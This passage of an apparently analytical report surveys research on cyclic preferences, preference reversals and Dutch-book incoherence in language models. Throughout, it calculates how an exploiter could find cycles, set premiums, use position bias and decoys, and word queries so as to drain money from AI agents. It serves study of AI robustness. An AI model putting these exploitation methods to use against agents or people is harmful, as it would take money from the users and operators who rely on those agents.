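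Ford and colleagues also divided a single change, such as a larger apartment, into smaller and smaller steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap between its direct answer for the whole change and the sum of its answers for the steps grew from 8% of the listed price with two steps to 36% with 16. All six models had larger gaps with 16 steps than with two, though the test covered only four changes. An exploiter might be able to profit by selling an upgrade in small steps and reversing it in one trade, or the other way round.

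Accept-or-refuse offers work badly with some models because those models accept almost anything. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models to vote on a tax that would pay for a public good in a watershed. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round trials, including when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. A binary search would end at the top of the price range for Claude Haiku 4.5. An exploiter wouldn't need a reversal to take money from such an agent. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra responded to price, voting yes 0% and 8% of the time at $3,000.

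Reversals may also occur when one option contains the other. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued a whole region less than the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. A model shown both would presumably choose the whole region, which would make these five cases reversals, but the tests compared only the values.

Reversals can also occur when a model gives scores instead of prices. *TrustJudge* (2025) studies models that judge other models' answers, and defines a "score-comparison inconsistency" as a conflict between the scores for two answers and a direct comparison of them. With scores from 1 to 5, many answers will tie, and an exploiter can't tell from a score what to charge.

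Researchers can also infer prices from choices. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms at various prices and fitted a statistical model to the choices. This avoids asking for a price, but the method assumes that one set of preferences explains all the choices, so it is a poor way to look for reversals. Paraphrasing the question also changed the fitted values greatly.

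*PriceBench* (2026), which tests models as booking agents, changed the format of the offers or asked the models to reason before answering. The models' ranking by willingness to pay stayed roughly the same, but the dollar amounts changed. An exploiter who measures prices in one format and trades in another may therefore find that the gap between A and B has shrunk or disappeared. It is safer to ask for prices in the same words and layout as the later offers.

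## How often language models answer in cycles

An exploiter that tries triples at random needs ten on average to find a cycle if 10% of triples are cyclic, and a thousand if 0.1% are. In measurements of language models, the cyclic share ranges from zero to perhaps 14%. Some papers report much higher figures for a broader kind of inconsistency, which can occur without a cycle.

### Seven models and fifty options

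*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests seven models on an unusually wide range of questions, using four tasks with 50 options each. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected human answers to such dilemmas.

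Anyone can download all seven models. Qwen 2.5 14B dates from 2024. DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 3 7B date from 2025, and Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B date from 2026. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

Each model answered every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. Two of these gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. The researchers labelled the options with random letters and discarded answers that named neither option. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, so even one answer per order and prompt version takes 9,800 queries for each model and task (own calculation).

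They then measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 75%, the shortfall is five percentage points, even though A still beats C easily.

Counting these violations alone would be misleading. Suppose an agent follows one ranking and answers wrongly 10% of the time on every pair. It satisfies the condition exactly. But in a finite sample, its observed rate of choosing A over C will be the highest of the three only about a third of the time, so about two-thirds of its triples will show some shortfall (own calculation). With enough answers per pair, hardly any of those triples will look cyclic.

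The researchers therefore measured how much shortfall a single noisy ranking would produce:

1. They scored each option by its average win rate against the other 49.
2. They fitted a curve that predicts how often one option beats another from the gap between their scores. The curve could have any shape as long as a larger gap never meant fewer wins.
3. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the average shortfall with the real one.

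The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task. It remained larger when the researchers analysed each prompt and order separately.

### One ranking or several

Their explanation is that a model has several rankings and uses a randomly chosen one for each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's answers. Each ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model, with some chance that a coin toss decides the answer instead.

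The table shows the excess shortfall in percentage points, followed by the effective number of rankings. That number is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. The human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so their effective number is 2.6.

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
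|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 / 3.5† | 9.2 / 2.4 | 6.3 / 4.9 | 7.7 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 1.9 | 2.4 / 1.0 | 4.1 / 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 / 1.6† | 7.8 / 4.9 | 1.7 / 3.0 | 2.1 / 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 / 1.9 | 3.9 / 2.8† | 3.0 / 3.0 | 5.5 / 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 / 2.0 | 2.6 / 3.9 | 1.7 / 2.2 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 / 3.1 | 3.3 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 3.1 / 1.0 |
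| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 2.9 | 0.02 / 1.1 | – / 3.0† |

† The fitting procedure did not converge well. The shortfall is the median over the eight combinations of prompt and order.

Six of the seven models had their largest excess on the moral dilemmas. The smallest model, OLMo 3 7B, had a larger excess than any other model on all four tasks, but Qwen 3.6 35B was nearly as inconsistent about pedestrians, so size alone does not explain the differences.

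On the factual tasks, much of the inconsistency came from particular options. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ranking. An exploiter could look for such options by checking which ones beat much stronger rivals and lose to much weaker ones.

The mixture predicted answers on pairs left out of the fitting as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases. The researchers did not compare it with a model that allows each answer to come from cyclic preferences, such as the blade-chest model. Their results are therefore good evidence against a single ranking, but weaker evidence for several consistent rankings. The larger counts of rankings are also uncertain, because in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse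 with five.

The mixture cannot explain all the violations in the table. In eight cases, the fit produced a single ranking, but the shortfall was still too large. A single Bradley–Terry ranking always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so something else must have caused those violations.

The order of the options may cause some cycles. Suppose a model picks whichever city comes first when two cities are close in size, and otherwise picks the larger one. If the smaller city always comes first, the model picks small over medium, medium over large, and large over small. These choices form a cycle even though the model can rank the cities correctly (own calculation). Analysing one order at a time therefore doesn't rule out a position effect. The pooled data contain both orders, and averaging them removes this cycle because the close pairs then come out at 50–50.

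For an exploiter, though, such a cycle may be as good as any other, because the exploiter decides which option comes first.

### Why these are not cycle rates

The paper reports that 5.7% of DeepSeek-R1 14B's triples of cities violated strong stochastic transitivity, as did 13.8% of its triples that included Denver. The appendix gives rates of 42% for the same model and task, 40% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 12% for Gemma 4 31B, but does not explain why the 42% differs from the 5.7%. An exploiter cannot use these figures to work out how many triples to try, because a triple can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle.

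Some of the violations are cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

If the mixture explanation is right, any such cycles are weak, because under a mixture of rankings at least one of the three choices in a cycle occurs no more than two-thirds of the time. Confirming such a weak cycle would take many repeats of each query.

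### Gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested directly for majority cycles in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They gave five sets of five gambles, three of them based on Tversky's experiments, to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, released in 2023 and 2024. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were chat or instruct models, trained further to respond to users.

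Each model answered every pair 20 times, 10 in each order, with nothing carried over between queries. Song and colleagues repeated this in six formats, writing the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize with or without a currency. The experiment took 60,000 queries.

For each of the 300 combinations of model, gambles and format, they calculated two Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with no restriction on the choice probabilities, and the other compared a mixture of rankings with no restriction. They found substantial evidence against transitivity in 11 of the 600 comparisons. Ten were failures of the mixture, and one was a failure of weak stochastic transitivity, which means a majority cycle.

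All 11 failures came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question gave the chance as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign. That format also produced the one failure of the weak condition, again in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Six of Tversky's eight selected students showed majority cycles on the same kind of gambles. The Llama models may have differed partly because they received exact numbers instead of Tversky's discs. They also had to answer with a single token, which left no room to work through the attributes one by one.

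But a model could pass this test without having any preferences. If it always picked the gamble listed first, combining the two orders would make it appear to choose each option half the time. The Bayes factor in favour of a mixture of rankings would then be about 19, above the 3.16 that Song and colleagues count as substantial evidence, and the test of weak stochastic transitivity would be inconclusive (own calculation, assuming a uniform prior). The base models' results consistently favoured the mixture, so some of them may simply have been indifferent or responding to position.

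It is therefore hard to estimate a cycle rate from this result. Each set of five gambles contains ten triples, so the 300 combinations contain 3,000 triples. One combination showed strong evidence of a cycle, but with only 20 answers per pair, cycles with small margins could easily have gone undetected.

### Portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* comes closer to measuring a cycle rate. The researchers asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They selected models that answer without reasoning first, and again limited each answer to a single token. For the seven open-weight models, they read the scores for the two answers directly, so sampling noise could not create a cycle. They averaged each comparison over both orders of the portfolios.

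The transitivity index is the share of cases in which a model that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.994 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 2025 | 0.994 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2025 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 0.986 |
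| Qwen 3 14B | 2025 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 0.968 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2025 | 0.957 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 0.857 |

The index counts a triple only if the first two answers form a chain, so cyclic triples may be overrepresented. Every cyclic triple meets this condition, but a consistent triple meets it only if the option that appears in both questions ranks between the other two, which happens a third of the time if that option is picked at random. For Qwen 3 8B, an index of 0.957 means that 4.3% of the counted triples are cyclic. The share of all triples is between about 1.5%, if the shared option was random, and 4.3%, if it always ranked in the middle of a consistent triple. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the range is about 5% to 14% (own calculation).

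The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 is less certain than the one for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers could not read Anthropic's internal scores and had to estimate preferences from repeated answers, so some of the cycles may be noise. They also limited the size of some tests to save money, and six correct chains out of seven would give an index of 0.857.

A perfect score also doesn't rule out a low rate of cycles. The open-weight test used 1,080 queries, enough to ask about 180 triples, with three pairs per triple and each pair in both orders. If 1.7% of a model's eligible triples were cyclic, it would still have about a 5% chance of showing no cycle among 180 of them (own calculation).

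The choices may have been so consistent because portfolios have only two attributes, return and risk, and a simple formula combining them accounted for most of the variation in the open-weight models' scores. Pedestrians and jokes have no such formula, and a model may weigh their features differently from one pair to the next.

The same study found two other weaknesses that an exploiter could use to create cycles. When the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite almost always picked the same label. If a model also favours the first position when three portfolios are nearly identical, an exploiter can show A before B, B before C and C before A, and the model will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The study averaged over both orders, which would hide this cycle. However, an exploiter could charge only a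 small premium for swapping nearly identical options.

The second weakness is that adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds between the original two by a factor of about 5.6 (own calculation), which could reverse a 60% to 40% preference. An exploiter might therefore be able to complete a cycle by adding such a decoy to one of the three menus.

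### Larger models and models used as judges

Mazeika and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, February 2025) studied language models' preferences over possible states of the world. They found that cycles became rarer as models grew, and that fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic for the largest models, though even those are now old. They also fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome one score plus random noise, so any remaining cycle counts as error.

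The portfolio results mostly show the same trend. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, the larger model had the higher index, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemma 4 31B, however, scored slightly lower than the older and much smaller Gemma 2 9B. The trend probably depends on training as well as size, and it gives an exploiter a reason to try small, cheap models first.

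Models that judge other models' answers compare long texts that differ in accuracy, style and completeness but are often of similar quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Xu and colleagues, found that such a judge's preferences can make a ranking depend on the baseline, the model that the others are compared with. Suppose a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If Y is the baseline, X wins and Z loses, which suggests the ranking X, Y, Z. If Z is the baseline, the ranking is Y, Z, X.

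*Back to Blackwell* describes two sources of these cycles. A judge may be inconsistent about a single criterion, or it may combine several criteria into one verdict. Splitting the verdict into separate criteria removes only the second source, which may be why it reduced cycles without eliminating them. A judge's cycle rate therefore depends on both the model and the number of criteria it has to combine.

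### Must a next-word predictor have cycles?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that cycles follow from how language models work and that no amount of scaling will remove them. If he is right, an exploiter can be sure that every such model has a cycle somewhere. The argument has four steps:

1. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Its output depends only on these probabilities, because it either picks the likeliest word or draws one at random.
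2. In an ideally rational model, the probabilities for related questions fit together. When it chooses between A and B, the probability of answering "A" should equal the total probability it gives to rankings with A above B. Goldstein calls this semantic coherence.
3. Training rewards a model for spreading its probability over several plausible continuations, so it will spread it over several rankings.
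4. If it spreads its probability over enough rankings, some set of three options will form a cycle.

In his example, a model gives the ranking ABC a probability of 40%, and BCA, CAB and CBA 20% each. The probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A are then all 60%. If the model always outputs the most likely answer, it makes all three choices every time. An exploiter would see a perfectly reliable cycle and need only three queries to find it, although the underlying mixture of rankings favors each choice by only 60% to 40%.

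The fourth step does not hold in general. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 1, and the model forms a ranking by drawing first one option and then another from the remaining two, each time with probability proportional to score. All six rankings are possible, and the most likely, ABC, has a probability of only 38%, less than in Goldstein's example. Yet A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time (own calculation). The model is uncertain and semantically coherent, but its most likely answers contain no cycle. The same method works for any number of options.

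A language model can also learn to behave roughly like this. In the portfolio study, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B so that the odds between two answers followed a chosen formula for return and risk, and its choices matched the target closely. The trained model still predicts the next word, but if it matched the formula exactly, its most likely answers would never form a cycle, however many portfolios it compared.

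Goldstein's case is stronger for models that draw their answers at random. As he points out, two rankings are enough to produce cyclic answers, because the model can use one for the first two questions and the other for the third. But two rankings can never produce a majority cycle, since the majority answer always matches the ranking with more weight. The cycle the exploiter sees is therefore a false alarm, which repeated queries remove.

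The second step describes an ideal that real models may not meet. Goldstein mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on a sentence saying that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may be unable to name the first woman in space. He also considers whether a model could break semantic coherence on purpose, for instance by deriving its choice between A and C from its answers about A–B and B–C, but he thinks this would make it worse at predicting text. Incoherence can also help the exploiter, because a model that doesn't meet the ideal can have stronger cycles than any mixture of rankings allows.

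The argument applies to separate prompts. Goldstein accepts that a model could stay consistent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. He also suggests that people might one day use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system, and that short conversations may be safer for this reason.

Even a sound proof that cycles exist would be little help in finding them. Goldstein does not settle how common they are, but notes that this depends on whether the model's rankings largely agree. If every way of dividing the probability among the six rankings of three options were equally likely, one triple in 16 would have a majority cycle, and finding one would take about 48 queries to a model that always gives its most likely answer (own calculation). But the proof might guarantee only one cyclic triple among thousands of options.

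### What the rates mean in queries

The next table converts three of the measured rates into the average number of queries needed to find one real cycle by testing random triples. All the query counts are this report's own calculations, for the case where the exploiter's options resemble those in the study and each triple takes three new queries. In the last column, 10% of answers are also wrong, and the exploiter checks every apparent cycle with the sequential test described earlier.

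| Source of the rate | Cyclic share of triples | Reliable answers | 10% wrong answers, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, portfolios | 5–14% | 21–57 | 43–105 |
| Qwen 3 8B, portfolios | 1.5–4.3% | 70–200 | 130–360 |
| Largest models in Mazeika and colleagues | below 1% | over 300 | over 525 |

As in the earlier example, about one in six of the cycles that pass this check at a rate of 1% would still be false.

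Batches would again take fewer queries. At the same rate, asking a reliable model about all 45 pairs of ten options would find 1.2 cyclic triples on average, while testing separate triples takes 300 queries to find one.

Llama 3 8B Instruct showed strong evidence of a majority cycle in one of the 30 combinations of gambles and format. If the other 29 had no cycle and the answers were reliable, an exploiter who tried the combinations in random order, asking about all ten pairs in each, would need about 155 queries on average to find the cycle (own calculation).

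These numbers may not apply to the best current models. The newest models in these experiments include Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, but none of the flagship models that the leading companies released in the second half of 2026. Ford and colleagues found inconsistencies in the more recent Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their price tests, but they did not measure cycles in direct choices.

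Most current flagship models can also reason before they answer, which the gamble and portfolio experiments did not allow. Reasoning may reduce cycles, but DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 3 7B could all reason first in the experiment with 50 options, and none was fully consistent.

An exploiter can estimate how often an untested model answers in cycles by sampling random triples. If 300 triples contain no cycle and the answers are reliable, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time (own calculation). This takes at most 900 queries.

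## From a located cycle to a working money pump

An agent gives up nothing when it chooses between two free options, so a cycle in its choices doesn't show that it will pay to trade around that cycle. For example, a language model whose cycle comes only from favouring the first option listed may refuse to pay anything for any swap. The exploiter still has to find out how much the agent will pay for each swap and check that it keeps paying.

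### Finding the premiums

Suppose an agent gives steady answers and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The exploiter finds the highest premium the agent will pay for each trade, one trade at a time. For the first, it starts the agent with C, offers B in exchange for C and a premium, and halves the range of possible premiums with each answer. If each highest premium is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $15, the exploiter needs four price queries per trade, or 12 for all three. If the premiums are $9, $7 and $3, the exploiter makes $19 each time the agent completes the cycle.

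This search assumes that an agent that would pay $8 for a swap would also pay $4, and that paying on one leg doesn't change what it will pay on the next. The second assumption is more doubtful, because after 20 rounds the agent is $380 poorer and may be less willing to pay. Setting the prices using a copy of the agent that has already paid for several rounds is therefore safer.

The exploiter only has to profit over the whole cycle, so it can even pay the agent to accept one of the trades. The earlier agent would pay $10 to move from A to B and $10 to move from B to C, but only $5 to move directly from A to C. If it would accept $5 to move back from C to A, the exploiter collects $20, pays out $5 and makes $15 a round. If the agent asked $20 to return to A, the exploiter would make no profit. As in the reversal pump, the agent's preferences are cyclic only once each option is bundled with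 a sum of money.

### What counts as reliable

One reasonable standard for a reliable pump is that the agent accepts each of the three legs, at the chosen premium, at least 95% of the time, and that the exploiter is 95% confident this holds for all three. Dividing the 5% error equally allows each leg a 1/60 chance of error. An agent that accepts 95% of offers accepts n in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 1/60 at n = 80. The exploiter therefore needs 80 straight acceptances per leg, or 240 in all (own calculation).

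A single attempt would need only 59 per leg, because one unreliable leg is enough to fail the whole test. Using 80 allows three attempts at different premiums within the same 5% error.

Even an agent that accepts 99% of offers on every leg passes the test only about 9% of the time, because it must accept all 240 offers. Allowing one refusal per leg raises the number of offers to 119 per leg, or 357 in all, and the same agent then passes about 30% of the time (own calculation).

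### Two query budgets

With steady answers, the budget for a cyclic triple is short:

- 120 choice queries to compare every pair in a random batch of 16 options
- 12 price queries to find the three premiums
- 240 offers to check them

The total is 372 queries if the first batch contains a cycle and 492 if the exploiter needs a second batch. These totals assume that cycles are fairly common, as in the agent with eleven blocks, where about 56% of batches contained one. They also assume that every premium lies on the 16-step grid and that the first check succeeds.

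The exploiter uses about two-thirds of the 372 queries to check that the agent is steady. If it already knew that, it could stop after 132. It can also skip some of the first 120 by ranking the batch and stopping at the first contradiction.

Noise greatly increases the number of queries needed in the first stage. Suppose the agent gives its more common answer 80% of the time on every pair. To keep the chance of misjudging any of the 120 pairs to at most 5%, we can allow each pair an error probability of 1/2,400. By Hoeffding's inequality, 44 queries per pair are enough, for a total of 5,280 before any pricing.

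Stopping early saves most of the queries. The sequential test settles a pair once one option is six wins ahead, which takes about ten queries on average, or 1,200 for the batch. If the batch contains exactly one cyclic triple, and the exploiter settles pairs in random order until it has settled all three pairs in that triple, it needs about 900 queries (own calculation).

This agent would still fail the test for a reliable pump. It accepts a free swap only 80% of the time, and presumably accepts less often when it has to pay. The exploiter can compensate by repeating refused offers. If a premium lowers the acceptance rate to 64% and the answers are independent, the agent accepts at least one of three offers 95% of the time. But the exploiter then has to choose between a low premium that the agent often accepts and a high one that it rarely accepts.

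### Making money from random answers

A simple model of that choice is the logistic one. Let g be the agent's preference gap on a leg, measured as the log-odds that it accepts the swap for free, and let κ be the amount by which each extra dollar of premium lowers the log-odds. The probability that the agent accepts a premium of x dollars is then

1 / (1 + e^(κx − g))

The average income per offer is x times this probability. With z = κx, it is highest when (z − 1)e^(z − g) = 1. At that premium, the agent accepts with probability (z − 1)/z, so the exploiter earns (z − 1)/κ per offer on average. The table gives the results for four gaps (own calculation).

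| Gap g | Accepts a free swap | Best premium | Accepts at that premium | Income per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.28/κ | 22% | 0.28/κ |
| 1 | 73% | 1.57/κ | 36% | 0.57/κ |
| 2 | 88% | 2.00/κ | 50% | 1.00/κ |
| 5 | 99% | 3.93/κ | 75% | 2.93/κ |

The first row describes an agent with no preference between two options. An exploiter can trade A for B and B for A indefinitely, repeating each offer until the agent accepts. If 1/κ is $10, the exploiter charges $12.80 per trade, the agent accepts about one offer in five, and the exploiter earns about $2.80 per offer without having found a cycle. A cycle with a gap of 2 on each leg earns $10 per offer, so finding it adds only about $7.20 per offer.

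The most profitable pump is usually not reliable. With g = 5, the exploiter could lower its premium until the agent accepted 95% of the time, but its income per offer would fall from 2.93/κ to 1.95/κ. With g = 2, the agent would accept even a free swap less than 95% of the time.

The exploiter doesn't have to find the best premium exactly. With g = 2, a premium 25% too high or too low reduces income by only about 6%. If the agent is steady, though, a premium just above the agent's limit earns nothing.

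When the gaps differ from leg to leg, the maximum income per offer depends only on their average (own derivation). Let r be the income per offer in units of 1/κ. Completing a leg with gap g and premium z takes 1 + e^(z − g) offers on average, so the best premium for a given r maximises z − r(1 + e^(z − g)). This gives z = g − ln r and leaves a surplus of g − ln r − r − 1. At the maximum income, the surpluses round the loop add up to zero, so r + ln r equals the average gap minus 1.

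If an agent gives each option a fixed value, the gaps around any loop sum to zero, and the exploiter can earn at most 0.28/κ per offer, whichever options it uses. To earn more, it must exploit the circular part of the agent's preferences, which can be profitable even when the majority choices form no cycle. In an earlier example, the agent takes A over B and B over C 83% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time. The gaps around the loop are 1.6, 1.6 and −0.2, which average 1.0, so the exploiter can earn 0.57/κ per offer. It charges a premium on all three legs.

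The model probably exaggerates how much a pump can earn from random answers, because many agents would refuse to pay for a pointless swap. If the agent's tendency to keep what it has lowers its log-odds of accepting by 2 on every leg, swapping equally liked options earns only 0.05/κ per offer, while the cycle with a gap of 2 earns 0.28/κ (own calculation).

### When the search pays for itself

Suppose the search takes Q queries, each query or offer costs c dollars, and the pump brings in R dollars per offer. After N offers, the profit is N(R − c) − Qc, so the exploiter breaks even at

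N = Qc / (R − c)

An agent with a gap of 2 gives its more common answer 88% of the time. If every gap in a batch is at least that large, settling the batch takes at most 27 repeats per pair, or 3,240 queries in total, which cost $32.40 at one cent each. The pump recovers that cost after four offers if R is $10, after 3,240 offers if R is two cents, and never if R is one cent or less (own calculation).

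When swapping equally liked options is also profitable, a search must lead to higher profits than swapping alone. A cycle with a gap of 2 earns 0.72/κ more per offer than swapping does. If the search runs on a copy, it pays for itself after Qcκ/0.72 offers, or five in the $10 example. If each query instead uses up a chance to trade with the real agent, the exploiter forgoes 0.28/κ per query. It then needs about 0.39 offers per query (0.28/0.72) to catch up, or about 1,250 offers after 3,240 queries (own calculation). An exploiter that can make only a few hundred offers should skip the search and start swapping.

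Search costs are a stronger objection to pumping one person than to pumping an AI system. If thousands of deployed copies share the same preferences, the exploiter can search once and use the resulting cycle on all of them. The exploiter still has to pay for each offer, so a premium below that cost is unprofitable at any scale.

### The money pump index

Economists have estimated what a pump could take from real shoppers. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, imagine a trader who buys each of a shopper's bundles at the prices of another date and resells it at the price the shopper paid. If the shopper bought bundle x at prices p and bundle x′ at prices p′, the trader's profit is

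p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)

where p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p. The money pump index divides this by the shopper's total spending on the bundles. With the buyer of tea and coffee described earlier, the trader pays $56 + $49 = $105 for bundles that it sells for $64 + $56 = $120, so it makes $15 and the index is 12.5% (own calculation).

Echenique and co-authors applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four supermarkets in a Midwestern American city over two years. The purchases of 396 households contained at least one cycle, but the index was typically only about 6%, or $12.80 on average monthly spending of $213. They could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational and that errors in the recorded prices had caused the violations. They call the trader "a fictional character", since nobody traded with these households.

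With 26 purchases per household, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles to check. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment of the same title, showed that even the mean or median index is computationally hard to find. But an exploiter needs only the most profitable matching of bundles to prices, which is a standard assignment problem that computers solve quickly.

That match can make money even if the shopper's preferences contain no cycle. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) points out that avoiding every money pump of this kind requires cyclical monotonicity, a stricter condition than ordinary consistency. Suppose someone buys one kilo of tea at $1 and later, after a pay rise, two kilos at $2 each. A trader could buy two kilos at the low price and one at the high price, for $4 in total, and sell all three to this shopper for $5 (own calculation). The profit comes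 from the change in price, and the shopper's choices are consistent.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and scored above 0.997 on average on a different index, the critical cost efficiency index. A score of 0.997 means that shrinking every budget by slightly more than 0.3% would remove the contradictions. However, a high score doesn't guarantee that a pump would earn little. Echenique et al. construct an example in which the efficiency index is a perfect 1 but the money pump index is close to 100%. Andrews also cites evidence that giving a model a specialist role, such as "biotechnology expert", makes its purchases substantially less consistent, which an exploiter who writes the prompt could use.

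### Money pumps and Dutch books for language models

Andrews credits Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) with observing that language models' intransitive preferences expose them to money pumps and that their incoherent probabilities expose them to Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. Chadwick et al. also proposed correcting the models' answers afterwards, which would protect a deployed agent even if the model did not change.

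The most detailed amounts concern Dutch books. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's next-day return falling in a given range. They calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave two separate ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave a probability of 81.67% to the return falling in either one. A bettor who stakes a third of a dollar on each range, and a third against the combination, makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

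The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. If the 14 queries cost one cent each, a bettor would have to stake about $68 against GPT-OSS-120B to cover them, but only about 70 cents against Mistral Small 3.2 (own calculation). GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation explains little of its inconsistency.

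The profit also depended on how the queries were worded and grouped. Adding irrelevant remarks increased it up to about tenfold. One of the most effective was a note from the user that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced the profit almost to zero. An exploiter would therefore do better to ask about each event separately, and a developer could protect an agent by having it consider related questions together.

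A Dutch book differs from a pump in how its profit grows. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test because multiplying all the stakes multiplies the profit. An exploiter can't raise a pump's premium this way, but it can repeat the trades. A limit on the agent's wealth also limits the profit from a Dutch book. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) studies models whose current forecast differs from the average forecast they would make after learning more. If the two differ by D, a bettor can be certain of taking up to D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth. A model that now gives an event a 30% chance, but whose later forecasts would average 40%, could lose about 9% of its wealth (own calculation).

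Andrews and Sarkar stress that the profits they report measure incoherence and are not financial returns. No model placed a bet, and a model that states a probability may decline to bet at the corresponding odds.

### Do stated preferences carry over into behaviour?

A similar doubt applies to choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they choose in pairwise comparisons. For each of seven models, they fitted a ranking to its choices among religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then did four kinds of writing task, including essays and translations, supposedly for a competition. If a model's work won, the sponsor would fund a stated outcome.

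Blind judges compared the work models did when promised an outcome near the top of their ranking with the work they did when promised one near the bottom. The judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and there was no significant improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to do well, quality improved in 25 of the 28. The models could do better work, but the promise of a preferred outcome didn't lead them to do it.

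A pump needs the agent to accept a swap. That is a choice, so it is much closer than working harder to the comparisons that the rankings predicted well. But the agent must also be willing to pay the premium. A model that chooses B over C in a questionnaire may refuse to pay for B when it manages a real budget under instructions to save money. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test trades, so their result doesn't show that pumps fail, but it does give an exploiter a good reason to test the premiums on an agent with the same instructions and budget as the real one.

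### What happened when experimenters pumped people

Economists have run money pumps on people with preference reversals. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) studied how arbitrage affects these reversals in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. Chu and Chu (1990) reported another experiment in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Chu and Chu made participants carry out the losing trades that their own answers implied. The participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they also avoided reversals on new pairs of gambles. Because the trades were compulsory, the experiment doesn't show that people would have accepted every trade freely.

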